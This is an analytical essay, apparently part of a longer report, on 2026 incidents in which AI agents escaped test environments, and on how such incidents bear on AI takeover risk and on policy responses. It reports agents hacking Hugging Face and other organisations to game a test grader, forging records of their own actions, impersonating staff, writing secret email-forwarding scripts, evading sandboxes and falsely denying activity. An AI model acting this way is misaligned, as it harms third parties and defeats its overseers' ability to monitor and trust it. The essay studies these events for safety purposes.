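Until 2026, people debating failed bids were guessing, because AI systems had not yet done anything comparable. Several times that year, AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks with tools and little supervision, left the environments where companies were testing or training them and got into other people's computers. As far as anyone has found, none was trying to seize power, and most seem to have been trying to pass a test.

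### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest case began during a routine test in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, and an unnamed research model that the company never meant to release. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a piece of secret data called the "flag". Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't lead to the flag. ExploitGym's creators put the share at 30% to 40%. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, had never been solved by any model.

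OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Many of those with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its three investigators worked for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the third worked for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

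The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One with a large computing budget became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of the assignments on the message board. Agents divided up the work, used agreed words to put an action on hold or veto it, and passed their notes to successors as their time ran out. They also got in each other's way and made confident predictions that were wrong. Some of their experiments crashed the agents running them. Agents with little time left volunteered for the riskiest experiments, because the results would help the others even if they ruined the volunteer's own test.

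On 10 July an agent found working login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and shared them with the other agents. Over the next three days the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the systems that process data for the live site. They took passwords, some internal data and four private collections of source code. They went from a foothold on one system to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a collective of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack.

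The attack was the type of incident that California's law on catastrophic risk addresses, but it did far too little damage to meet the law's $1 billion threshold. California has since sued OpenAI, and according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), the state alleges that repairs occupied Hugging Face's security team for two weeks. Even if that work had cost $10 million, which seems high, it would be a hundredth of the threshold.

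#### How long it took to notice

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, about two days after the break-in began. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (2026). OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, and the company connected it to the attack on Hugging Face the next day.

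OpenAI had seen earlier signs, however:

- 8 May: an agent in training could not open the files that its task required. It tried to get round the block on internet access and failed.
- 26 May: other agents succeeded. Around the same time, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and activity on an early message board.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and decided that the run could continue.
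- 4 and 5 July: the agents' traffic knocked out the shared service. OpenAI discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it, took it offline and made repairs. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI took 73 days from 8 May to recognise what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to spot warnings and to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says that its incident-response leaders did not understand in early July what the message board meant. The agents had done little to hide from people, and most of the delay seems to have come from staff treating each sign as a technical fault or as normal for a hacking test.

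### The apparent aim

METR had an AI model sort the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and each could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the test's automatic grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to a task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
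| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main reason was to understand the grader, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or other agents' records.

The row for infrastructure and login details is the closest to power-seeking. Two-thirds of the agents sought more access in general because it might be useful, which is a small example of the resource-gathering behind the worry about takeover. But their goal was a test score, and they showed no sign of trying to keep what they gathered for anything larger.

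The attack was also based on a mistake. The agents had worked out within hours how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they concluded from the paper that introduced ExploitGym that a grader would review the record of their work and reject any flag they had not obtained properly. OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to fool the grader they expected, and broke into a company to find out more about it.

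They did recognise that they were breaking the rules. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed some restraint:

- One decided that the activity was malicious and kept out of it.
- Another had the power to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and held back, citing the ethical risk, but carried on with the rest of the attack.
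- A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to some data. Another agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the email was never sent.

These were exceptions. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began joined in. Between three and six of all the agents METR studied considered alerting a human, but none did, usually because it was not their task or they saw no easy way to do it.

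These findings call for caution. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and the records were very long, so they left most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. They warn that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, so its summaries may be too favorable to those agents. They did not check the classification of motives closely. OpenAI also limited the dates they could examine, ending on 13 July. Later events included an incident on 19 July, when agents from a different model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to OpenAI's own systems.

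Still, the main finding has support beyond the classification. The agents spent most of the week researching how to trick the grader, which is consistent with what they wrote.

### Other cases in 2026

Anthropic, like OpenAI, lost track of its agents. At the end of July, it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, the earliest in April. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

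The UK AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, or about 8% of runs. Because the sample is small, the underlying rate could be anywhere from roughly 5% to 14%. Even at 5%, a company that started 10,000 agents would have about 500 runs in which an agent overstepped its instructions. The rate probably depends heavily on the tasks, so it can't be assumed to hold in ordinary use.

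In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was at the centre of another case, which did not involve a hacking test. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian-language account, the research company Trajectory Labs gave about 40 agents the impossible task of obtaining the official answers to non-existent problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark owned by the research organisation Epoch AI. Trajectory Labs repeatedly instructed the agents never to stop or give up, but did not directly instruct them to hack websites or pose as staff.

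The agents probed Epoch's website for administrator passwords and posed as its staff. In three hours they sent 36,411 requests to a test address Epoch had set up. They also sent 487 messages on a hotline Epoch had opened for agents to contact its employees, and tried more than 200 times to read confidential test records. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents noticed and went back to the real one. Epoch relied on Trajectory Labs to identify the model behind the agents and could not confirm it independently.

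OpenAI's agents also reached government systems. On 25 September, the company disclosed unexpected activity on several American government sites, according to Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). The agents also got into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* is mostly about the tone in which the company reported this. California alleges that agents gained access to a foreign government's databases of health information, which is probably the same case.

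In mid-October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported further cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical, but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened.

The strangest case was a small one, which OpenAI's automatic monitoring caught in a training run on 17 October and the company described on 18 November. According to Cornelißen (2026), *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie*, an agent was writing a document about health and fitness priorities when the system shortened the agent's working memory to a summary, a routine step to save space. The summary was accurate, but the agent went looking for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. When it couldn't find one, it assumed a colleague had rebuilt the environment, and wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing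 email to an unauthorised address. In its reasoning it called the recipient an "attacker".

An OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly blind-copy emails, but the scripts never ran and no email went out. Schock (2026) points out in *OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie* that the agent continued with its error even after it had looked at its real task.

In two cases, the agents' attempts failed. Also in November, according to Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data*, the security company NewCore found that two copies of xAI's assistant Grok Bot had made 31 unapproved requests for company data over five days, all of which NewCore's gateway blocked. One employee had turned down the bot's offers of recurring work four times in one afternoon, and it tried again the next morning. When someone asked about the requests, the bot denied making them. In October, according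 to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the AI company Cohere said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Capabilities shown | Absent or not used | Apparent aim | Harm | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, July | Finding and using unknown flaws; coordinating hundreds of agents; misleading automatic checks | Persuading people; weapons research; sound planning; sustained hiding from people | Learning how a test was scored | Passwords, code and some data taken; two weeks of repairs | Hugging Face: about 2 days. OpenAI: 8 days, or 73 from the first sign |
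| Claude models and three organisations, from April | Breaking into real systems; getting others to run a malicious package | Unclear | Apparently, completing security tests | Three break-ins; package ran on 15 systems | Disclosed after as much as three or four months |
| UK institute's tests | Acting beyond instructions in 10 runs | Any such action in the other 112 runs | Apparently, completing security tests | None known | Unclear |
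| Gemini agents and Epoch AI, October | Persistence; posing as staff; telling a copied website from the real one | Concluding that the task was impossible, and stopping | Answers to problems that did not exist | Heavy unwanted traffic | While the agents were still active |
| OpenAI agents and the Medicare portal | Getting into a government website | Unclear | Unclear | Alleged access to health data | Unclear; months in some similar cases |
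| OpenAI agent and the email scripts, October | Writing scripts for secret copying | Running them; keeping to the task | None that fits the task | None | Unclear; disclosed after 32 days |
| Grok Bot and company data, November | Repeated requests after a refusal; false denial | Getting past the gateway | Routine check-ins, according to xAI | None | Blocked within minutes |

Hacking is the strongest capability in the table, and the Hugging Face agents combined it with coordination. They also had some ability to conceal what they did, because they learned to falsify parts of the record of their own actions. METR found successful falsification in about 7% of the records it examined. But the agents were trying to deceive a grading program, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to evade people. They also had a rudimentary form of self-maintenance, because their notes remained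 after they stopped running. When Hugging Face withdrew their access, though, some of those still running decided to wait until it came back.

Of the capabilities a takeover would require, planning looks like the weakest, as Toner's account of uneven progress would suggest. The agents could divide a complicated project among hundreds of participants, but they never tested the assumption the whole project depended on. The Gemini agents kept working on a task that had no solution. Instructions and training encouraged this persistence, so it may not reflect a limit on what the models can do, but a takeover attempt by agents that behaved this way would probably go wrong early.

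None of the known harm comes near the lowest line on the severity scale. The agents' aims explain this at least as well as any lack of ability. Those inside Hugging Face could have deleted running machines, and one of them refrained. A person who wanted to do damage could have used the same access to do more harm, and the criminals and spies who already attack companies with AI have motives that these agents lacked. So the small harm from the 2026 incidents is not good evidence that the same capabilities would do little harm if somebody directed them at a hospital network or a widely used piece of software.

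### A warning that neither side described

In the debate about failed takeover bids, one side expected an AI to behave well until it could win, and the other expected misbehaviour to escalate in steps from minor cases, such as a robot hiding dust. The Hugging Face attack does not fit neatly into that progression. The agents' aim was about as modest as the robot's, since they wanted a good mark for work they had not done, but their means included unknown software flaws, stolen credentials and several hundred accomplices. Neither side had discussed an AI that would go to such lengths for so little, or with so little concern about whether people were watching.

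The argument that a misaligned AI would wait hardly applies to these agents. Each had one task and at most a few days to do it, so it had no later opportunity to wait for. Some of their reasoning follows the logic of an AI with nothing to lose. One agent with a large budget left hesitated to end its run early for the sake of an experiment, then gave in after others urged it on: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It had decided that its own test was probably lost, so in the terms used earlier, b was close to zero and even a long shot was worth taking. An AI with goals that extend beyond its current task might decide differently.

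The evidence on coordination is more troubling. METR describes one agent that refused outright and none that reported anything. Many agents also gave up some of their own chances of success to help agents with different tasks, which copies that cared only about their own results would not have done. This weakens the comforting idea that some AIs in a group would expose the others.

This does not show that the same agents would have joined a takeover. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate on shared work, and METR suggests that they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. Going along with cheating on a test is also much less serious than going along with a takeover. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done anything worse.

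The Hugging Face attack also casts doubt on the simulation's assumption that a thousand AIs would make independent errors. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, and they shared their biggest mistake, which was believing that a grader read their records. They also talked to each other, which spread the mistake further. This looks more like one shared error than many independent ones, although the few agents that refused or hesitated show that copies do differ.

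Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gave her personal view in a post on Planned Obsolescence. She called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last. It did at least come before any catastrophe, and it caused little harm.

### Is "rogue" the right word?

There are good arguments against reading much into these events, and the best is that the models ran without some of their usual safeguards. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests, because it wanted to measure what its models could do. It later repeated the test with the instructions and software that its customers' agents run under, and the tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous steps.

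These are preliminary experiments by the company whose models were at fault, but the direction of the effect is believable. Even so, a hundredfold reduction would be cancelled out if customers ran a hundred times as many agents. Developers will also keep testing models without safeguards, since there is no other way to learn their full abilities.

Another objection is that people chose the conditions. Trajectory Labs set an impossible task and forbade its agents to give up, so it is not surprising that they kept trying. OpenAI describes its own case as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, a very persistent model and messages from other agents. The figures support the point about impossible tasks. The tasks that no model had solved were only 22% of ExploitGym, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

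However, OpenAI's own investigation suggests that the behaviour came partly from a tendency the agents already had, though the combination of circumstances may have been rare. During training, some agents found ways to copy an answer they should have worked out, and the training process rewarded them for it. In at least one of the training runs behind the research model, attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common as training went on. The first agent to try to get round OpenAI's controls, in May, was filling in a spreadsheet.

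Fortune (2026) wrote in a section heading that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was only completing a task. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the attack, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was rather cautious. On this view, "rogue" is a misleading word for software that pursues the goal its makers gave it, too literally and with too much access.

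Grok Bot is the strongest example for this side. xAI explained that the requests came from a background feature that checks connected accounts, which the company had built in and left on by default. A bot that does what it was designed to do has not gone rogue, although Grok Bot's false statement that it had been idle is harder to excuse.

The description "pursuing a fixed goal" fits the Hugging Face case less well. METR's investigators, who read the agents' reasoning a few weeks after Fortune's July article, found that the agents knew they were breaking the rules. A fixed goal also doesn't explain why an agent would sacrifice its own test for another agent's. It doesn't explain the email scripts at all, since they served no goal that anyone had set. The agent behind them seems to have lost track of its task and slipped into some other scenario, perhaps one that resembled a security exercise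 from its training. Both "rogue" and "pursuing a fixed goal" make its behavior sound more purposeful than it was.

"Misaligned", which OpenAI also uses, is a better word for most of these cases because the agents did things their developers did not intend, and the word implies neither malice nor a plan. But any description that focuses on the agents can draw attention away from the people who ran them. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture at OpenAI that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that every major AI laboratory had identified misaligned activity as a challenge and that the state's lawsuit singled OpenAI out. No court has yet tested the state's allegations.

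Even the number of incidents depends on what is counted. Bonta's office says OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, and Infobae reports that the company had made only 27 of these cases public. Inc. Russia reports that, according to the state, OpenAI privately notified dozens of organisations that its agents had intruded on their systems, in some cases reaching employees' personal data. A count like this could include a blocked request for a calendar and a three-day attack by 700 agents as one incident each. Bonta's office also says that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the 80 cases, so outsiders can't tell how many were serious.

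## When a disaster counts as evidence of takeover risk

Ajeya Cotra called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot. An event can be a warning shot because it gives a careful observer good reason to think takeover is more likely than they had thought, or because it frightens enough people into acting. Either can happen without the other, since an experiment known only to specialists may be excellent evidence, and a false rumour about an AI could start a panic.

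### What a careful observer should conclude

An observer might give a 10% chance to the claim that current training methods produce AIs that would seize power if they could. How far a new event should change that estimate depends on how much more likely the event was if the claim is true than if it is false, not on the number of victims.

Suppose a gang uses an AI to shut down the computers of several hospitals and demands a ransom. Criminals would do this with any tool that hacks well, so the attack is about as likely whether or not AIs have ambitions of their own. The observer should therefore stay at 10%.

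Now imagine that engineers discover an AI secretly collecting passwords to its developer's systems and deleting the traces, although nobody asked it to. Suppose the chance of such an incident in the next few years is 50% if the claim is true and 10% if it is false, because a harmless AI might behave this way through some quirk of its training. Out of 1,000 worlds that look like ours today, the claim is true in 100, and the incident happens in 50 of them. The claim is false in the other 900, and the incident happens in 90 of them. For an observer who sees the incident, the probability that the claim is true is therefore 50 out of 140, or about 36%.

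Multiplying odds gives the same answer more quickly. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The incident is five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the odds become 5 to 9, a probability of about 36%.

The ratio of 5 is invented, and the right one depends on how many innocent explanations remain. If AIs with no wish for power often imitate the scheming machines in their training data, the ratio might be only 2, and the observer should move to 18%. Engineers could also raise the ratio. One proposal, from an online discussion of warnings, is that engineers who catch an AI trying to escape should let the attempt continue in a simulated outside world and watch what it does. If the AI went on to gather money and weapons, innocent explanations would look much weaker. A ratio of 20 would move the observer to 69%.

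A few years without such an incident are evidence too. With the figures above, they should lower an observer's estimate from 10% to about 6%, assuming that people were looking and that half of AIs with ambitions would slip up. If most such AIs would wait, as the last two sections discussed, and only 15% would slip up, her estimate would fall only to 9.5%.

The Hugging Face attack falls in between. It is close to proof that training can produce agents that knowingly break rules. But agents that only aim for a good test score would do that too, so it is weaker evidence about whether agents would seize power. With a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which is a guess, the observer's estimate would rise to 14%.

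| Event | Plausible harm | Times likelier if the claim is true (invented) | Belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person releases an engineered disease with AI help | Millions of deaths | 1 | 10% |
| Criminals or a hostile state use AI to black out a region | Hundreds of billions of dollars | 1 | 10% |
| Agents break into a company to pass a test | Small so far | 1.5 | 14% |
| An AI secretly gathers access that nobody asked it to gather | Possibly none | 5 | 36% |
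| An AI tries to seize power and people stop it | Anything from none to millions of deaths | 50 | 85% |

A careful observer would probably learn the least about takeover from the disasters most likely to do great harm with only some dangerous capabilities. These disasters do so much harm partly because a person provides the motive and a virus or shared network spreads the damage, and neither depends on the AI's goals. For example, a disease that kills 10 million people instead of 10,000 differs mainly in how it spreads.

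#### What sceptics say would move them

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", who have excellent records at predicting world events. The typical sceptic gave a 0.1% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The participants then predicted how their own estimates would change if various events happened by 2030.

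A question about cyberattacks had almost no effect. The median sceptic's estimate would go from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's would stay at 21%. But if AIs killed large numbers of people in one event and then even more in another, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1.3%, multiplying the odds by about 13. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that such killings would prove the sceptics wrong both in expecting AI to do little harm by 2030 and in expecting society to control it well. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, reports in its summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, that the sceptics usually distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

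The worried group's answers were less stable. After about ten minutes' thought, their median estimate if the killings happened was 37%. After an hour, it was 17%, lower than the 23% they gave if the killings didn't happen. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The answers probably varied because killings by AI would be a sign that AI is more dangerous than people thought, but might also push governments to make it safer, so the estimate can go either way.

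These are 22 people's forecasts of how they would react, and their real reactions may differ. The worried participants mostly said that new policies would barely change their estimates, but three of them lowered their estimates during the project because politicians and the public had started to take notice.

### The objection that it will be the wrong AI

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, don't expect alarm to track the evidence of takeover risk. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI able to defeat humanity won't make a clumsy mistake that leaves time to switch it off, so a clear disaster will almost certainly come from "a much dumber AI". They also don't expect harm to grow in proportion to ability. They argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence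 won't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as our distant primate ancestors didn't get a tenth of the way to the Moon.

They give the example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a bioweapon that kills a large part of the population. AI companies might reply that the real danger was always AI in the wrong hands, so they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies might say that the model was too stupid to notice and that the answer is a more intelligent one.

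Both replies have some merit. A more capable model may well be better at spotting a disguised request, and faster vaccine design would save lives. But a company could train a model to refuse more reliably, or build a specialised one for vaccines, without racing to make general models as powerful as possible. Companies would probably use these replies to justify much more than they support.

Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a lesser disaster could end the race to superintelligence if enough people in government were already worried about it and ready to use the opportunity.

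The terrorist's attack can still be evidence of takeover risk, because a takeover requires both an AI that would seize power and a failure by developers and governments to stop it. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 10% chance that AIs would seize power and, if they would, a 20% chance that people would fail to stop them. Her estimate of takeover is then 2%. The attack gives her no reason to change the 10%. But an inquiry might find that the model's safeguards were easy to get round, that nobody at the company read the alerts, and that the government had no power to withdraw the model. If this raises the 20% to 40%, her estimate of takeover doubles to 4%.

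The argument works better for some failures than for others. A filter that blocks dangerous questions protects against misuse by users, and a company with a bad filter might still be good at containing its own agents. But some protections help with both, such as reading the alerts, guarding the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and being willing to shut down a profitable system. Their failure is evidence about takeover risk even if the culprit is human. If people handled a misuse disaster quickly and well, the observer should lower her estimate of that risk.

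Whether anyone can find the cause also matters. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced it to a probable fault in the wiring near a leaky cooling line, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares say AI companies cannot trace failures to their causes like this. When a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without knowing what went wrong inside it.

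METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack did somewhat better, because it found the mistaken belief about a grader that led the agents there. But it found this by reading what the agents wrote, which may not be reliable, rather than by examining the models' internals.

### What it takes to alarm people

An analysis posted online in 2026, by writers who want an immediate halt to the development of more powerful general AI, sets out eight conditions that an event must meet before it leads to effective action:

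- Likely: it could plausibly happen, given what we know now.
- Timely: it happens while there is still time to prevent something worse.
- Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
- Sudden: it happens quickly enough for people to experience it as one shared moment.
- Unexpected: the audience had not already predicted it.
- Attributed to AI: people believe that AI caused it.
- Causing backlash: it makes people hostile to further AI development instead of enthusiastic about it.
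- With a response ready: a well-prepared policy exists, and it has influential supporters.

Only some of the eight conditions have much to do with evidence. The writers point out that AI doesn't have to be responsible, as long as people think it is, so an event could in principle meet all eight and give a careful observer no reason to change her mind about takeover risk. The list is also designed around the goal of a halt, and someone who wanted only better safety testing would need less backlash.

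The writers applied the first seven conditions to several disasters, leaving out the last because it depends more on preparation than on the event. The table summarizes their reasoning about two of these disasters and adds the last row.

| Condition | Pandemic started with AI help | Cyberattack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible | Very plausible |
| Timely | Doubtful | Probably |
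| Visceral | Yes | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
| Sudden | Yes | Doubtful |
| Unexpected | Yes | Only if the harm or the AI's role is extraordinary |
| Attributed to AI | Probably not | Probably |
| Causing backlash | Probably not | Probably not, unless disruption continues |
| With a response ready | For pandemics, more than for AI | For cyber defence, more than for AI |

#### A pandemic

A pandemic would frighten people more than anything else on the list, but they might never learn that AI was involved. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19 and where the 1918 influenza began. Even if they proved that someone had made a virus, it might carry no sign that AI had helped.

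The AI company's records would be the best hope of showing that AI played a role in the disaster, but they might not reveal it. Companies delete many conversations unless their systems flag them as dangerous, and a system that failed to block the attacker may also have failed to flag the conversation. A company might prefer to hide its part in the disaster. The attacker could also split the work between several accounts and models, or use a freely downloadable model that no company monitors.

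Even with proof that AI helped cause a pandemic, people might want more AI, because it would be helping to design vaccines and track the outbreak. The obvious response would be to prepare better for pandemics. The warning would also come at a bad time, because a severe pandemic would exhaust governments while possibly doing little to slow AI companies.

#### An attack on infrastructure

An attack on infrastructure has nearly the opposite problem. AI's role would be easier to identify, but if every attack involves AI, its involvement will soon stop being news. In 2025 and 2026, attackers broke into nine Mexican government agencies, and they changed their code so quickly that it was clear they were using AI. According to the analysis, the next attack on infrastructure is almost certain to involve AI.

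How strongly an attack impresses the public depends less on its technical sophistication than on how much it disrupts daily life. The Colonial Pipeline attack caused petrol queues and panic buying and drew the White House in directly, although the hackers never touched the pipeline's controls. The hackers who attacked Ukraine's grid did cut the power, yet few people outside the security world remember it.

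Neither attack would surprise people now, because films have depicted them for decades and experts have warned about them for years. When a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, people could make sense of it without changing their view of the world. Investigators had not confirmed that AI played any role by the time the analysis appeared.

People would probably direct their anger elsewhere as well. When Anthropic asked why it should keep releasing models that hackers misuse, it answered that the same abilities are crucial for defence. If a rival state carried out the attack during a crisis, the public would blame that state. The writers think this could change if the disruption lasted long enough to make people doubt that AI can defend against AI.

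#### Different audiences

Officials may react less to good evidence of misalignment than to events that are poor evidence of it. A commenter in one online discussion thought that AI researchers would be alarmed if a model secretly copied its own weights, but that national security officials might conclude that something odd had happened and the company had fixed it. The commenter expected officials to react more strongly to an AI that could design a new weapon of mass destruction, break into critical infrastructure or suddenly transform a military.

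Such events could bring attention and money to AI policy. But they would make it harder to argue for measures against AIs that pursue their own goals, because people would see the events as the work of an enemy with a powerful tool.

### Getting used to it

People could also fail to react because the danger grows in small steps. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the writer Gwern uses the example of Sydney, the personality that emerged from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 and threatened some users. Sydney could not carry out its threats, so people found them funny and made jokes and songs about it. Microsoft patched the behaviour, and by the time other companies' models could imitate Sydney on request, hardly anyone was interested.

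Gwern thinks early warnings will always look like this. An AI too weak to do harm will look clumsy when it tries, and people will laugh at it as they laugh at a small child who threatens to kill them. The child's threats are funny because children almost always grow up into decent adults, but nobody can say that about AI. Each time nothing terrible follows, people with a reason to carry on will infer that the danger was exaggerated. Investigators of industrial accidents call this the normalisation of deviance, and usually find a long series of ignored near misses before an accident.

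Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same with escape attempts. They think an AI that tries a little harder than the last one won't be news, a more competent attempt after that will seem familiar, and then one will succeed.

With armed robots, the steps are physical and well documented. The 2026 analysis lists quadcopters hunting individual soldiers in Ukraine, Russian soldiers surrendering to machines, and, in April 2026, unmanned systems capturing a position by themselves. None of these became a shared warning for the world. Many people see the robots as a way to save soldiers' lives, and Ukraine's General Staff credits them with cutting casualties by up to 30%.

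Habituation is partly a mistake about evidence. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that AIs would seize power when they could, and she then sees ten incidents, each 1.2 times as likely if they would as if they wouldn't. Any one incident raises her estimate to about 12%, which is easy to ignore, but all ten together should raise it to 41%. This calculation assumes the incidents are independent. Incidents caused by the same flaw in the same company's models are not, so a tenth escape for the same reason adds little to what she learned from the first.

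A long series of harmless incidents can even be reassuring. It is good evidence that the defences work if capable AIs tried hard to escape and were stopped each time, but evidence of almost nothing if the AIs were weak or barely trying.

### How high is the bar?

Whether there will be warnings depends heavily on what counts as one. Gwern calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", and complains that in practice people define it as whatever will convince them. Explicit definitions set very different thresholds.

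In one online exchange, someone counted an early AI's behavior in a boat-racing game as a minor warning. The AI had learned to go round in circles to collect points, which taught researchers what happens when the score rewards the wrong thing. The other person was thinking of a death or millions of dollars in losses. He was confident there would be plenty of evidence of danger, but he wanted to reserve the word "warning" for events that would alarm people who ignore evidence. They disagreed mostly about the meaning of the word, so their forecasts sounded much further apart than they were.

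Kokotajlo first defined a warning as an event that would make a substantial fraction of the relevant people substantially more worried, then settled on a stricter test, that it would change the minds of more than half of the sceptics. A commenter on his post objected that COVID-19 would probably fail this test as a warning about existential pandemics, and that under it there might never again be a warning about any existential risk.

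*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, another online post, counts a warning shot as convincing only if more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. The 2026 analysis also requires effective action in time.

| What counts as a warning | Will there be one? |
|---|---|
| An incident gives researchers evidence of danger | There have been several already |
| An AI's misbehaviour kills someone or costs millions | Probably |
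| Many people in government and AI research become much more worried | Plausibly |
| More than half of the sceptics change their minds | Probably not |
| More than half of policymakers want to stop AI development | Unclear, and it need not be because of takeover |
| Governments act effectively before it is too late | Quite possibly never, according to the 2026 analysis |

The bar of half the sceptics is very high for people who start where the forecasters did. The secret collection of passwords that took our observer from 10% to 36% would take someone at 0.1% only to 0.5%. That person would need five independent incidents of this kind to reach 76%. A sceptic who hears about one and carries on as before may be reasoning well from her starting estimate.

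People can want a halt without believing that a catastrophe is probable. One of the sceptics in the 2023 study wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". An official who moved from 0.1% to 1.3% might support a halt while still thinking takeover very unlikely. Others might support one because of jobs or a pandemic, in which case policy would change without any change in their beliefs about takeover.

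But a warning might also lead people from one false hope to another. A commenter on the post about policymakers expected many of them to drop the safety plan that had just failed and adopt the next one offered.

Requiring a more dramatic event as evidence also leaves less time to respond. The same post describes a researcher who said he would change his mind if an AI took control of a data centre. The writer thought that would probably be too late. There may be a point after which people can no longer reverse the spread of advanced AI, and they could pass it without noticing. A more dramatic event is more likely to come after that point.

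*The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* attacks the hope that small disasters will bring easy support for AI safety, partly because it is terrible for safety campaigners to hope for disasters. The hope also depends on several things going right. To estimate how likely warnings were to save a world otherwise headed for doom, one forecaster considered four steps. A warning has to happen, people worried about AI need a good plan, they must have the influence to get it adopted, and the plan has to work. The forecaster gave the first step a 75% chance. If each of the others had a 50% chance, the overall chance would be about 9%.

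## How governments and companies respond to warnings

Three of that forecaster's four steps come after the warning, and older disasters suggest how those steps tend to go. The useful things to compare are what changed, how long it took, and whether the change dealt with what had gone wrong.

### Earlier warnings

#### Two reactor accidents

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and turned down the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted, though very little radiation got out. The presidential commission that investigated, led by John Kemeny, found that the same kind of valve had stuck at an Ohio plant in 1977 and that the operators there had made the same mistake. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had urged it to send customers clearer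 instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the accident.

Kemeny's commission blamed training, control rooms and the regulator's attitudes more than the hardware, and the response mostly addressed those problems. Within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident, the industry had founded an institute to inspect its own plants. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered better training and clearer control panels.

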